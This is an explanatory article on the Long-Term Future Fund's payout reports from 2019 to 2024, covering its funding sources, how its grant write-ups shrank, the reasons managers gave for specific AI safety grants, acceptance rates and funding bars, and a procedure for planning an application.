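# Reading Long-Term Future Fund payout reports to learn what AI safety funders value

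## The fund and how its reports changed from 2019 to 2024

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a donor-supported fund that made mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, above all those from artificial intelligence. It began in 2017 and closed in August 2026. Its parent body, EA Funds, reported in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. For most of its existence, the fund published payout reports, which list the grants from one period and give a fund manager's reasons for some or all of them. Applicants read these reports to learn what gets funded.

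### Who gave the money and who decided

EA Funds also ran funds for animal welfare, global health and the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organisations, founded EA Funds in 2017 and ran it until 2020. The two then worked separately within a larger charity, Effective Ventures, and planned to merge in July 2025.

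Anyone could donate to the fund. In early 2019, an unexpected gift of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks, according to the *April 2019* report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Larger funders came in as the grants grew. The *July 2021* report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) records $675,000 from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. After two more large grants at the end of that year, Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, guessed in the December 2021 report (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) that small donors would no longer be enough. Open Philanthropy, a very large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, according to the *April 2023* report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

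That dependence was awkward, because Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 EA Funds announced a separation from Open Philanthropy. Bergal would step down as chair, and Open Philanthropy would temporarily match small donors' gifts two to one. Money was short that year, so the fund raised its funding bar, the expected value a project had to reach. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to its early-2023 level by the time of the last report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

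Most of the fund managers who judged applications were part-time contractors. In 2019 they combined independent votes with discussion until they agreed on a list. By 2021 they were scoring applications and had begun to invite temporary guest managers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report (2021) mentions one application to which four of six managers gave the highest possible score. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund leaned towards approving an application when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because it expected to find rare big successes more often this way than by choosing applications that everyone mildly liked.

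The managers only recommended grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) opened the forum version of its April 2019 report with a warning that every grant in it still had to pass CEA's checks. CEA twice turned down Lauren Lee's request for $20,000 to work on preventing burnout among people in the field. The first version did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and the second fell outside what CEA saw as the fund's historical scope. A private donor paid instead. Mikhail Yagudin asked for $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to winners of mathematics olympiads, and another private donor funded this before CEA had reached a decision.

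The typical grant, however, was a stipend that covered some months of living costs while a person did research or studied in order to do research later (which the managers called "upskilling"). The fund also supported small projects, such as a workshop, a summer school or a run of podcast episodes, and a few established organisations. EA Funds told applicants to expect between $5,000 and $200,000. The mean grant was about $42,000 in April 2019 and about $38,000 in the last report, so the fund grew by making more grants rather than larger ones. It often funded work before anyone else would. For example, it was the first significant funder of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety.

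### What a payout report contains

Each report lists recipients, amounts and purposes, usually giving the purpose in one line. The reports are unusual because they also include write-ups, in which a manager explains a single grant. In the early reports, the manager most excited about a grant normally wrote the write-up, and its length depended heavily on the manager. In the April 2019 report, Helen Toner covered a careers workshop in two sentences, while Oliver Habryka quoted applications at length, gave his reasons and then listed his doubts, including whether the funded research would work at all.

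Habryka's stated reason for doing this was that funders in effective altruism gave little feedback to anyone, so the write-ups should give the real causes of a decision even where a more publicly defensible argument was available. Other managers included less, but still disclosed things that funders rarely print. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report (2019), Alex Zhu disclosed friendships with several grantees, one of whom was living with Zhu at the time. In the fund's *April 2020* report (2020), Jonas Vollmer, an adviser, estimated a 35% chance that an encyclopedia project would still be well maintained in the longer term.

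### Eight reports compared

The table below covers eight of the fund's reports. It leaves out others, including Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2020 grant recommendations*, which covers ten projects. The last column roughly measures detail by dividing the length of the whole report, including introductions and application excerpts, by the number of grants. For April 2019 the divisor is 23, because the report also explains the two grants that CEA did not fund.

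| Report | Period covered | Grants | Total paid | Authors | Published | Grants with a real write-up | Characters per grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | First-quarter round | 21 | $875,150 | Toner, Wage, Zhu, Habryka | April 2019, by its title | All, plus 2 unfunded | 3,700 |
| August 2019 | Third-quarter round | 13 | $415,697 | Toner, Zhu, Habryka | Undated | All | 8,900 |
| April 2020 | Round paid in April 2020 | 12 | $488,350 or $552,900 | Wage, Vollmer, Habryka, Toner, Gleave | Undated | All | 1,500 |
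| May 2021 | From November 2020 | 27 | $1,650,795 | Bergal, Gleave, Habryka and guests | 27 May 2021 | All or nearly all | 3,900 |
| July 2021 | To July 2021 | 18 | $982,469 | Bergal, Habryka, Gleave, Hubinger, Rodriguez | After 13 November 2021 | All or nearly all | 1,700 |
| December 2021 | August to December 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | Bergal, Habryka, Gleave, Hubinger | 18 August 2022 | About 20 | 840 |
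| April 2023 | January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | Bergal, Zhang, Habryka, Parikh, Larsen, Graves | July 2023 or later | 15 | 240 |
| March 2024 | May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5,363,105 | Zhang, with Parikh and seven others | Late May 2024 or later | 6 | 170 |

The heading of the April 2020 report gives a total of $488,350, but the grants listed under it add up to $552,900. The heading also gives 13 grantees for 12 grants, perhaps because two people shared one. The date at the top of a report on EA Funds' website is a payout date, which is easy to mistake for the publication date. The April 2023 report, for instance, is dated 1 April 2023 but gives the fund's reserves as of 3 July.

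Publication dates for the middle reports come from the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, which hosted both Bergal's *Long-Term Future Fund: May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021) and Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* (2022). The last report has no date, but it mentions Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model that the AI company Anthropic released in late May 2024.

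### Why the managers wrote less

The write-ups shrank unevenly. They were longest in August 2019, at close to 1,500 words a grant, and took extra help to produce. Habryka shared the first drafts with a colleague, Ben Pace, and Aaron Gertler edited them. By April 2020 the average had fallen by more than four-fifths. Habryka opened that round's write-ups by explaining that the pandemic had upset plans for longer ones, and that Habryka had also decided to spend less time on the fund, having become less excited about what it could achieve at the margin. Habryka gave only about a 40% chance that longer write-ups would follow for that round or the next.

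This first drop came when one prolific writer had less time. The number of grants cannot explain it, since the April 2020 round was the smallest of the eight. The May 2021 report also suggests that the average depended more on who was writing than on the number of grants. There were more grants than before, but the average rose back above its April 2019 level. The fund had a new team by then, and Adam Gleave in particular wrote at length on matters such as when to pay for a doctorate.

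From late 2021 the managers gave a different reason, the volume of applications and grants. Applications averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal wrote in the December 2021 report that the write-ups were shorter because there were more grants and managers had limited time, and that most future grants would get one sentence, with more for those that were large or particularly interesting. In autumn 2022 Caleb Parikh, who had taken over running EA Funds, wrote *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022), which called the payout reports excellent but slow and time-consuming. Parikh preferred that managers spend their time evaluating grants.

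The database Parikh was announcing lists the fund, grantee, amount and a short summary for each public grant, but not the reasons for making it. Parikh hoped it would help applicants see whether an idea was in scope. EA Funds' *Grants Database* has since grown to 1,591 grants from all its funds, made between 2017 and 2025, in a file anyone can download.

The number of grants only partly explains why so few got a real write-up. At the May 2021 report's rate of words per grant, the 327 grants in the April 2023 report would have needed about 200,000 words. But the next report covered fewer than half as many grants, and the share with a real write-up stayed between 4% and 5%. By then the managers had chosen a different kind of report. Linchuan Zhang wrote all six write-ups in the later report, and the managers who had led each investigation reviewed them, so most are one colleague's summary of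 another's decision. Zhang also warned that these grants were unlikely to be typical and referred donors to separate posts about the funding bar. The April 2023 report had already begun this change by including appendices, requested by the fund's lawyers, on eligibility and how the managers set stipends.

The reports also took longer to appear. Bergal and colleagues described the July 2021 report as "substantially delayed", and it appeared at least three and a half months after the period it covers. The December 2021 report took nearly eight months. Readers had to wait about a year and a half for a report on a January 2022 grant, though after October 2022 the database would have shown that the grant existed.

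### Optional reports

In May 2021, the managers already showed each report to the people in it before publication. They could also withhold a name or pass an application to a private donor who required no public report. On 13 November 2021, Bergal and Vollmer, posting as abergal and Jonas_ (2021), announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that any applicant could decline a public report. Declining would very rarely affect the chances of an individual or new organisation, but it might slightly lower those of an established organisation.

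Bergal explained in the comments that several people had said they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Some might fear for their job prospects, and others might be asking for money for mental health support. Bergal wanted the fund to be a default source of money for individuals and judged that funding more people was worth the loss of transparency, but some donors immediately disagreed.

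The fund left only 2 grantees out of its December 2021 report, against 34 grants, but it left 52 out of the April 2023 report. Those 52 had received $1.41 million. The April 2023 report gives a total of 327 grants, but its table has only about 260 lines, so the total seems to include the missing 52. If so, the fund left 16% of its grants and about 12% of its money out of the report. If the 52 were additional to the 327, the share of grants would be 14%. About 70 of the lines in the table have "Anonymous" in place of a name.

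For the period to March 2024, the managers counted both the grantees they left out (13, who received $529,819) and those they anonymised (another 25, who received $790,251). These groups accounted for 9% and 18% of the 141 grants paid, and together they received about a quarter of the money. The shares fall to 8% and 16% when measured against all 159 approved grants, some of which had not been paid. Zhang wrote in the report that about 10% of grants were anonymous, which is closer to the share left out than to the share anonymised.

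### After March 2024

No payout report for any later period appears to exist, though the fund was still operating. In December 2024, *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (Linch, calebp and Habryka, 2024) invited applications for a new round and promised answers by the end of March. For the last two years of grants, a reader has at best a line in the database.

The fund closed on 11 August 2026, the date that the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page (2026) gives for the launch of a successor. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the old fund no longer takes applications or donations. Parikh, its last head, explained the decision in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the fund started, few others made grants in AI safety, but by the time it closed, several were making them in high volume. The managers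 thought their other work was more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started a funding platform called Lightcone Commons. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmakers gain the deep knowledge of a field that they need to make good grants.

The remaining reason was friction with CEA. Many of the grants that excited the managers most, such as those to individuals, companies or work close to policy, also carried the most legal risk for CEA. Over time Parikh had begun to adjust which grants to consider to fit what CEA could handle. Parikh thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA but did not want to make it personally. Some kinds of project may therefore be rare in the reports for reasons that had little to do with merit.

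About $3.7 million was left. The managers set aside three-quarters of it for existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, and gave the rest to the successor as a seed grant. They did not hand over the fund's name. Parikh thought the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and that a new team under the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned. EA Funds and CEA had said in their merger announcement that they would consider renaming a fund if its staff changed sharply, and that this fund was the most likely case. Yet the fund had already replaced most of its people once without changing its name. Of the four managers who wrote the April 2019 report, only Habryka was among the nine people who wrote the last one.

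## The reasons given for grants in 2019 and 2021

When Habryka set out in April 2019 to give the real reasons for each grant rather than the most defensible ones, part of the aim was to help readers understand later decisions. Many of these write-ups therefore contain a general belief about people or projects, as well as Habryka's hesitations about the case at hand. Four questions bring out most of what an applicant can use:

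1. What counted for the grant? The one-line purpose is often not the answer, because managers sometimes backed a person while doubting the project.
2. What counted against it? A doubt that the manager overcame gives some idea of where the limit lay, especially if it reduced the amount.
3. Whose judgement did the manager rely on? It could be the manager's own reading of the work, a trusted researcher's reference or another funder's investigation.
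4. What would a renewal require? Managers sometimes wrote down what they would want to see next time, which is the closest they came to setting a standard in advance.

### Six grants from April 2019

Habryka wrote up all six of these grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report. One gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a computer science doctoral student, to spend more time on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Turner had proposed a way to measure how much an AI agent changes its surroundings, so that designers could limit the change. Habryka thought that work on such "impact measures" was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment, and knew other researchers who agreed.

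Habryka liked how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public on LessWrong, a discussion site that Habryka worked on, and had asked for criticism early. Turner had also started on open problems before finishing the usual background reading. Habryka asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the research direction. Without references from researchers who were excited about Turner's work, Habryka would have recommended a smaller grant or none.

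Tegan McCaslin also received $30,000, for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. Habryka had read only a little of McCaslin's work and did not base the decision on it. McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a research group, and was looking for a new job. Habryka argued that it is easier to find a new place for someone who has shown skill and earned trust than to find a newcomer. McCaslin also needed runway, or enough money to work for some months without other income. Salaries in the field were low, so people who lost a job soon had to seek short-term income when they should have been learning or trying out at other organisations. If McCaslin asked for more money for solo research in six months, Habryka planned to spend much more time reading the output and asking how McCaslin had chosen the questions.

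Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, asked for $150,000 and got $70,000. Habryka thought it provided a valuable service and was impressed by how readily its team helped other organisations. But nobody worked on it full-time, and Habryka believed that projects of this kind go much better when they have one person's full attention. Habryka also worried that Metaculus was competing with the better-resourced Good Judgment Project. The $70,000 was partly to help Metaculus hire a full-time leader, and Habryka could imagine recommending the full amount if it found a competent one.

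Robert Miles received $39,000 largely because of a rare skill, explaining AI safety on video. Many people wrote explanations, but Miles was the only one Habryka knew who had put serious effort into getting better at video. Miles's own videos averaged about 20,000 views. Habryka also liked that Miles presented AI safety as a technical problem for computer scientists and didn't set researchers against each other. Miles often asked researchers which ideas needed better explanations, and Habryka did not expect Miles to do anything drastic alone. Habryka's main reservation was that Miles had earlier applied to make videos for another project, RAISE, which Habryka was sceptical of. Habryka thought Miles should concentrate on independent videos, but the grant left Miles free to choose.

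Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 for several months of study before a doctorate in machine learning. It was the recommendation Habryka felt least confident about that round. Habryka did not know Lummis well and had heard good reports but not looked into them, but an event Lummis had run with an earlier grant had gone well. Habryka was comfortable with lighter checks because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do serious harm.

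The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory behind AI alignment, received only $50,000 even though Habryka called it one of the most competent teams in the field. The argument for a small grant was that MIRI already had solid funding, so more money would add little, but Habryka was unsure about this. If a few projects do far more good than the rest, and what makes them good (such as their staff and choice of problem) stays the same as they grow, a funder should perhaps keep funding the projects it thinks are best. But Habryka doubted that anyone could identify those few reliably, and thought that too much money could lead an organisation to hire too fast.

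The size of a grant is therefore a poor guide to how highly a manager rated the recipient. The round's largest grant, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality. Habryka had more doubts about the organization, but without the grant it might have had to lay off staff.

### How much depended on the author

Habryka wrote 15 of the 23 write-ups in that report, so it mostly shows what Habryka valued in 2019, not what the fund as a whole valued. Matt Wage wrote four, each much shorter. Wage gave two brief reasons for granting Shahar Avin $40,000 for AI strategy research: the managers thought well of Avin's past work, and several people they trusted had recommended the grant. Those reasons answer two of the four questions, but Wage mentioned no doubts and no terms for renewal. For a $26,250 biosecurity meeting, Wage described the event and mentioned introducing the organiser to experienced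 people, but gave no reason for the grant.

Helen Toner favored funding the careers workshop because AI governance was hard to enter and the plan looked promising. A reader cannot tell whether she had doubts. But even a short write-up can contain a usable rule, as when Wage explained that Ought, a non-profit applying alignment ideas to real products, got a small grant because it had more trouble hiring than raising money. Habryka made a similar argument about MIRI.

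Alex Zhu wrote up three grants of $30,000 each, to Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. The descriptions of the research differ, but the reasons for funding it are almost the same. Zhu found each person's research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety in every conversation with them. MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three grantees' work, and one of those researchers had recommended Girardo. An applicant who had never met Zhu could learn little from these reasons, except that conversations with a fund manager could count for a great deal.

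Individual managers gained more say partway through the round, as Habryka explained in the comments on the forum version, *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). Some managers disliked the first voting method because it favoured grants that nobody was strongly excited about. Under the second, each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, largely at their own discretion unless a colleague objected. The second method produced nearly the same list as the first, adding one grant and dropping one.

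Readers of the same thread worried that applicants needed to know a manager. In reply, Habryka reported never having dealt directly with about six of the grantees in Habryka's own write-ups. A referral from someone the managers trusted, or a record of good judgement in public discussions, mattered a good deal. A referral from the economist Tyler Cowen counted in one applicant's favour, but Habryka gave it less weight because it was unclear how freely Cowen gave referrals. Habryka estimated that an applicant without any such evidence needed at least another 5 hours of checking, and often 10. Some good plans failed because the managers did not have that time.

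### The same questions in 2021

By 2021, different people were writing most of the reasons. Zhu had left early in 2020, and the fund recruited Asya Bergal and Adam Gleave that year because it wanted managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* report (2020). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, joined as a guest manager for the spring 2021 report. Parikh later explained in the fund's closing announcement that it had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted to fund.

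Two of Bergal's write-ups in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report show how this worked for teaching and media projects. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, received $71,500 to improve a free online course on the economics of advanced AI. Bergal had read much of a survey paper that Korinek co-wrote, skimmed the trial version of the course and watched parts of the lectures. Bergal hoped the course would draw a few able economists into longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Bergal worried that courses with broad appeal can misrepresent the idea, but considered Korinek careful. Bergal's greater doubt was that the 50 students Korinek wanted to finish the first run were probably too few to include even one who would become really excited. The grant still made sense to Bergal because the course was likely to run again.

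Daniel Filan asked for $5,280 to edit, transcribe and record a podcast in which researchers discuss their work on AI risk. Bergal had already listened to or read several episodes and thought that informal conversation could reveal researchers' motives and their confidence in their conclusions better than papers do. Each episode had 200 to 400 downloads. One guide put that in the top 10% to 25% of podcasts, but Bergal called this a dubious measure and thought it was too early to judge the podcast's success. The downloads and a few listeners' accounts were still enough to justify the grant.

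Gleave was harder to persuade about Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research after a doctorate in another area of computer science. Gleave thought it was hard to be productive in isolation, and so set a fairly high bar for long independent projects. It helped that Shimi had research experience from the doctorate, about an hour a week of mentoring from Hubinger, and a plan to join an organisation once pandemic conditions made jobs easier to find. Gleave also admired a literature review that Shimi had published. Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations, but Gleave did not know that field well enough to judge them and relied mainly on the newer AI work.

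Hubinger had the fewest doubts about the grant to John Wentworth, who received $35,000 to test the "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that the concepts people use are natural enough features of the world for AI systems to learn similar ones. Hubinger found the research very exciting, and two other MIRI researchers also thought highly of Wentworth's work. But Hubinger would have supported Wentworth anyway, arguing that researchers who had already done good work should have "a sort of tenure" so that they could follow ideas that others did not find exciting. Habryka had backed Turner in 2019 on similar grounds, and Hubinger stated them as a general rule.

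None of these four write-ups sets terms for a renewal, but the fund judged repeat grantees largely on their earlier work. Turner received a third grant of $30,000 in the same report. Habryka had closely examined the last two applications, and other researchers still found the work valuable, so Habryka did little new checking. McCaslin's third grant was for $80,401, and Daniel Eth, another guest manager, supported it mainly because of what the first two had produced. Eth had read McCaslin's report comparing the brains of birds and primates and skimmed a draft comparing biological evolution with machine learning. Eth thought the questions were important and neglected, but that the work suffered from having very few data points. Eth also warned that people who do research alone for years can lose touch with a field's concerns and get too little feedback, and advised McCaslin to share unfinished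 work more widely.

Gleave wrote the most direct warning about Joe Collman, who was also receiving a third grant, of $35,000. Bergal and colleagues record in the July 2021 report that Collman had found a new problem in "debate", a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. But Gleave would usually expect a clear record of successful projects from someone who had been funded for several years. Gleave gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was high-risk, and intended to put more weight on concrete output next time.

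Researchers who had produced a lot could get more freedom. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $50,000 for Wentworth to spend six months on general research, not tied to a particular project. Hubinger thought Wentworth had enough experience to work this way. A private donor paid because the managers believed at the time that an open-ended grant might include work the charity could not fund.

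### What stayed constant and what changed

In both years, visible past work, references the managers trusted and a plan with little potential for harm helped applicants. The managers also asked what would happen without the grant.

Non-academic past work also counted, such as Turner's book reviews, Miles's videos and Filan's podcast episodes. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) offers some evidence that it was sensible to look for past work. Sempere looked up 23 grants from November 2018 and April 2019 and judged 11 at least as successful as expected. Six had disappointed or failed, and six had left too little information to judge. Miles did better than expected, with nine videos since the grant averaging 107,000 views. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better than the others. However, Sempere relied on quick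 web searches, which favour people who publish, so the method may exaggerate the pattern.

Fund managers used references somewhat differently in 2021 than in 2019. In 2019 Habryka mostly deferred to other researchers about Turner's work. In 2021 Hubinger could assess Wentworth's research directly, so colleagues' opinions confirmed a view that Hubinger already held. Managers still relied on references where they knew less. For one applicant who wanted to study biology, Bergal had a reference from a biosecurity researcher and had also spoken with the applicant.

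The fund continued to check small grants less closely, and these grants became much smaller. In April 2019 the minimum grant was $10,000, the amount Lummis received, and Habryka estimated that each grant cost CEA around $2,000 in overhead. In July 2021 Fabio Haenel received $1,571 for a two-week summer school on science diplomacy. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, had met Haenel and had a good impression, and Bergal left it to Haenel to judge whether the course was useful. The small size of a $3,273 research grant to David Reber lowered Hubinger's bar for funding it, but it was not a large factor because Hubinger did not think AI safety was very short of money.

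The managers looked most closely at what would happen without the grant when someone asked them to pay for a degree. Gleave worried about adverse selection, because most strong doctoral candidates can get money elsewhere and those who apply to a small fund are disproportionately people whom other funders have rejected. This objection did not apply to Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a doctorate in Britain, because Brexit had made most of the usual funding unavailable and five universities had offered Elders a place. Kristaps Zilgalvis, the biology applicant, also received $250,000, for four years at the University of California San Diego. Without the grant, Zilgalvis expected to work for some years first or take out a large loan. Bergal remained somewhat worried that paying for undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretended to care about the cause.

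Some of the reasoning also became more explicit. Gleave estimated the value of extra money for doctoral students, using the example of one at Oxford with a stipend of about $21,000 a year. Another $20,000 a year might give the student two to eight more hours of productive work a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. Gleave would be very excited to pay $50 an hour for a typical junior safety researcher's time, would weakly favour paying $100 and would lean against paying $200. Those figures could be four times higher or lower for a particular person. The 2021 reports also note when managers stayed out of a decision, as Hubinger did for Shimi.

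The managers' opinions of research directions changed more than these criteria did. By September 2020 Habryka was still sceptical of impact measures but substantially more open to them, partly because of Turner's work since the first grant. Hubinger's excitement about natural abstractions was one researcher's view in early 2021. Neither opinion is evidence of which topics funders favour in 2026.

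## Using later reports and near misses to plan an application

To find where the funding bar was, an applicant needs examples of applications that fell just below it or that the fund managers disagreed about. A list of funded projects leaves out rejected applications and doesn't show which grants barely cleared the bar. The fund published some of these closer cases from 2023 onwards, mostly in fictionalised form. The later reports also give acceptance rates, which are easy to mistake for a measure of the bar.

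### Acceptance rates and grant sizes

Desk rejections are applications that the managers turned down at first sight. Leaving them out of the count makes the acceptance rate look higher.

| Period | Acceptance rate without desk rejections | Acceptance rate with desk rejections | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2021 | 54% | Not given | About $61,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% | About $37,000 |
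| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% (159 of 672) | 19.3% (159 of 825) | About $38,000 |

The two columns imply that the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications in the middle period and 19% in the last, so the fall happened among applications that got a full evaluation.

The mean grant sizes are a poor guide to how much to request. A reader commenting on the fund's posts in 2023 calculated that the 5th and 95th percentiles of its grants were $2,000 and $169,000. The mean of a small round also depends heavily on a few large grants. One $250,000 grant for a doctorate among the 34 grants of late 2021 would have raised that round's mean by more than $5,000.

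### Why the acceptance rate and the bar can move apart

In August 2023, Zhang and Parikh explained the Long-Term Future Fund's scoring in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a post for donors. One manager investigated each application and scored it from -5 to +5, and other managers could add scores. Zero meant that the grant would do as much good as burning the money. The fund approved an application if its average score passed a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 at the time of the post.

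The bar rose further that autumn, then fell back to its early-2023 level (about 2.5, if the managers scored consistently). The 23.7% in the table averages over months with quite different bars, so it does not describe the bar at the end of the period.

The higher bar probably explains only part of the fall in the acceptance rate. Bergal and colleagues estimated in the April 2023 report that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022. That would cut a 50% acceptance rate to 36%, still well above 23.7%. The even higher bar in autumn 2023 must explain some of the difference, and a change in who applied may explain the rest.

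Suppose a fund gets 100 applications and 40 clear its bar. The next year the same 100 people apply, along with 100 weaker applicants, of whom 5 clear it. The acceptance rate drops from 40% to 22.5%, although the bar hasn't moved. Stronger applicants would raise the rate, and could keep it steady even if the bar went up. An acceptance rate is therefore a reasonable guide to how often the fund turns people down, but not to how good a project has to be.

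### Which projects passed at which budget

The August 2023 post comes closer to answering that. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs from the top, which showed how far down the list a given budget would reach. Parikh and Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget group, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional ones. The table lists some of these fictional applications. Each project would get money at the budget shown but probably not at the next smaller one.

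| Budget for six months | Threshold | Fictional projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science to look for new ways that AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
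| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations after an earlier grant without substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Lower than ever before | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution ($40,000) |

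(Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. Agent foundations is theoretical work on how an ideal agent would reason and act.)

The ranking is rough because managers scored carefully only near the threshold. Clear acceptances and rejections didn't need precise scores. The descriptions also leave out most of what the managers knew about each applicant, and that knowledge mattered a lot.

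Some comparisons are still useful. The interpretability researcher and the researcher moving into agent foundations both have a relevant doctorate and want a year of funding. The second asks for $35,000 less but ranks well below the first. The obvious difference is that the second had an earlier grant that produced little, though the managers may also have preferred interpretability as a topic.

The master's graduate working with a senior researcher clears a threshold of 2.5, but a mentor's enthusiasm is evidently not enough by itself. Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a top university who wants funding for a project lasting 6 to 12 months. This applicant might have a fairly prominent mentor who is excited about the project when the fund managers are not. Zhang thought the median such application would fall a bit below 2.5. More signs of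 dedication, a longer record in the area or exceptional talent would help, while any sign of deceit or reckless independent action would hurt.

### The later lists

In November 2023 the managers published ten more fictionalised cases, each based on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months that the fund had narrowly rejected for lack of money. These were among the best rejected applications, and some of the applicants had good records. One applicant, who wanted $50,000 to spend nine months building lie detectors for language models, had two workshop papers and an earlier grant from the fund. That grant had gone fairly well, but its results weren't in the top 5% of the previous year's.

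Another near miss came from a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies, who wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. The physics student in the August table wanted to make a similar move and cleared a much higher bar than most. The student asked for less than $1,900 a month and the engineer for more than $8,300. The amount requested probably wasn't the only reason for the different outcomes, but it did matter for applications near the bar. To get a project over the bar, the fund fairly often offered less than the applicant had requested, although a 20% cut was often unattractive to people with other options.

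By the following spring, the fund's bar for grants had dropped slightly. Zhang and colleagues told donors to read the November list as grants that the fund would now narrowly accept. An application rejected in late 2023 could therefore have succeeded that spring, so the rejection is weak evidence that the project was bad.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* (2024) is the least informative of the three lists. It describes nine fictionalised cases from the previous six months, some narrowly accepted and some narrowly rejected, without giving the verdicts. It does show how strong a borderline applicant could be. One had published on DNA screening, and industry bodies had adopted the resulting guidelines. Another wanted only $6,000 to work at weekends on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs, and had already published at major machine learning venues.

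### Two real grants from the March 2024 report

Zhang's write-up of Logan Smith's grant is the closest match for anyone seeking an interpretability stipend. Smith received $40,000 for six months, an amount the fund had been paying every six months for two years. The stated purpose was to build language model tools for alignment researchers, but Zhang justifies the grant by citing different work, in which Smith's team used sparse autoencoders to break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. Anthropic later published similar research, and Zhang believed the company had hired some of the independent researchers the fund supported.

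Zhang, who was not an expert, considered this some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field read a draft and strongly disagreed, saying that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because its evidence was good enough for others to build on, while the independent work had settled little. Zhang published the objection but could not resolve it. The write-up is useful mainly as a description of success, since it leaves out why the fund first backed Smith.

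The grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development shows more about the funding bar because it is a rare case of a named project with arguments both for and against funding. The non-profit, which runs websites and other services for people entering AI safety, had around 15 projects and asked for $99,330, mostly for stipends. The manager who led the investigation strongly supported the grant, but two others who studied it closely doubted that it cleared the bar. They thought the group might be spread too thin, and that weak websites could put newcomers off the whole field. Habryka was not especially excited by any one project but had heard from many people whom the group had helped. The managers voted to approve the grant.

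### A procedure for reading the reports

An applicant can combine these sources in five steps:

1. Choose a few grants of similar type, size and date. The public database is the quickest place to find them.
2. Note who wrote each explanation, and whether that person made the decision or summarised a colleague's.
3. List the reasons and the reservations separately, using the four questions from the 2019 and 2021 write-ups.
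4. Find the nearest cases that failed or only just passed, and work out how they differ from the successful ones.
5. Decide what evidence the application needs to put it on the right side of that difference.

The last step is about evidence for a project the applicant already wants to do. Zhang and Parikh advised against reshaping applications to look like those in the higher tiers of their post. They didn't expect this to improve the project or its chance of a grant, because an applicant's own interest in the work matters so much.

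### A worked example

Suppose that someone with a recent master's degree in machine learning wants $40,000 for six months. The plan is to test whether a method for finding concepts inside small language models also works on larger ones. These are the nearest cases:

| Case | Date | Request | Cost per month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith, interpretability | March 2024 report | $40,000 for 6 months | $6,700 | Funded |
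| Machine learning PhD, new interpretability method (fictional) | August 2023 | $120,000 for 12 months | $10,000 | Passes at a $1 million budget |
| Software engineer moving into AI safety (fictional) | November 2023 | $50,000 for 6 months | $8,300 | Narrowly rejected |
| Published researcher, detecting deception in models (fictional) | November 2024 | $60,000 for 6 months | $10,000 | Near the bar, verdict not given |

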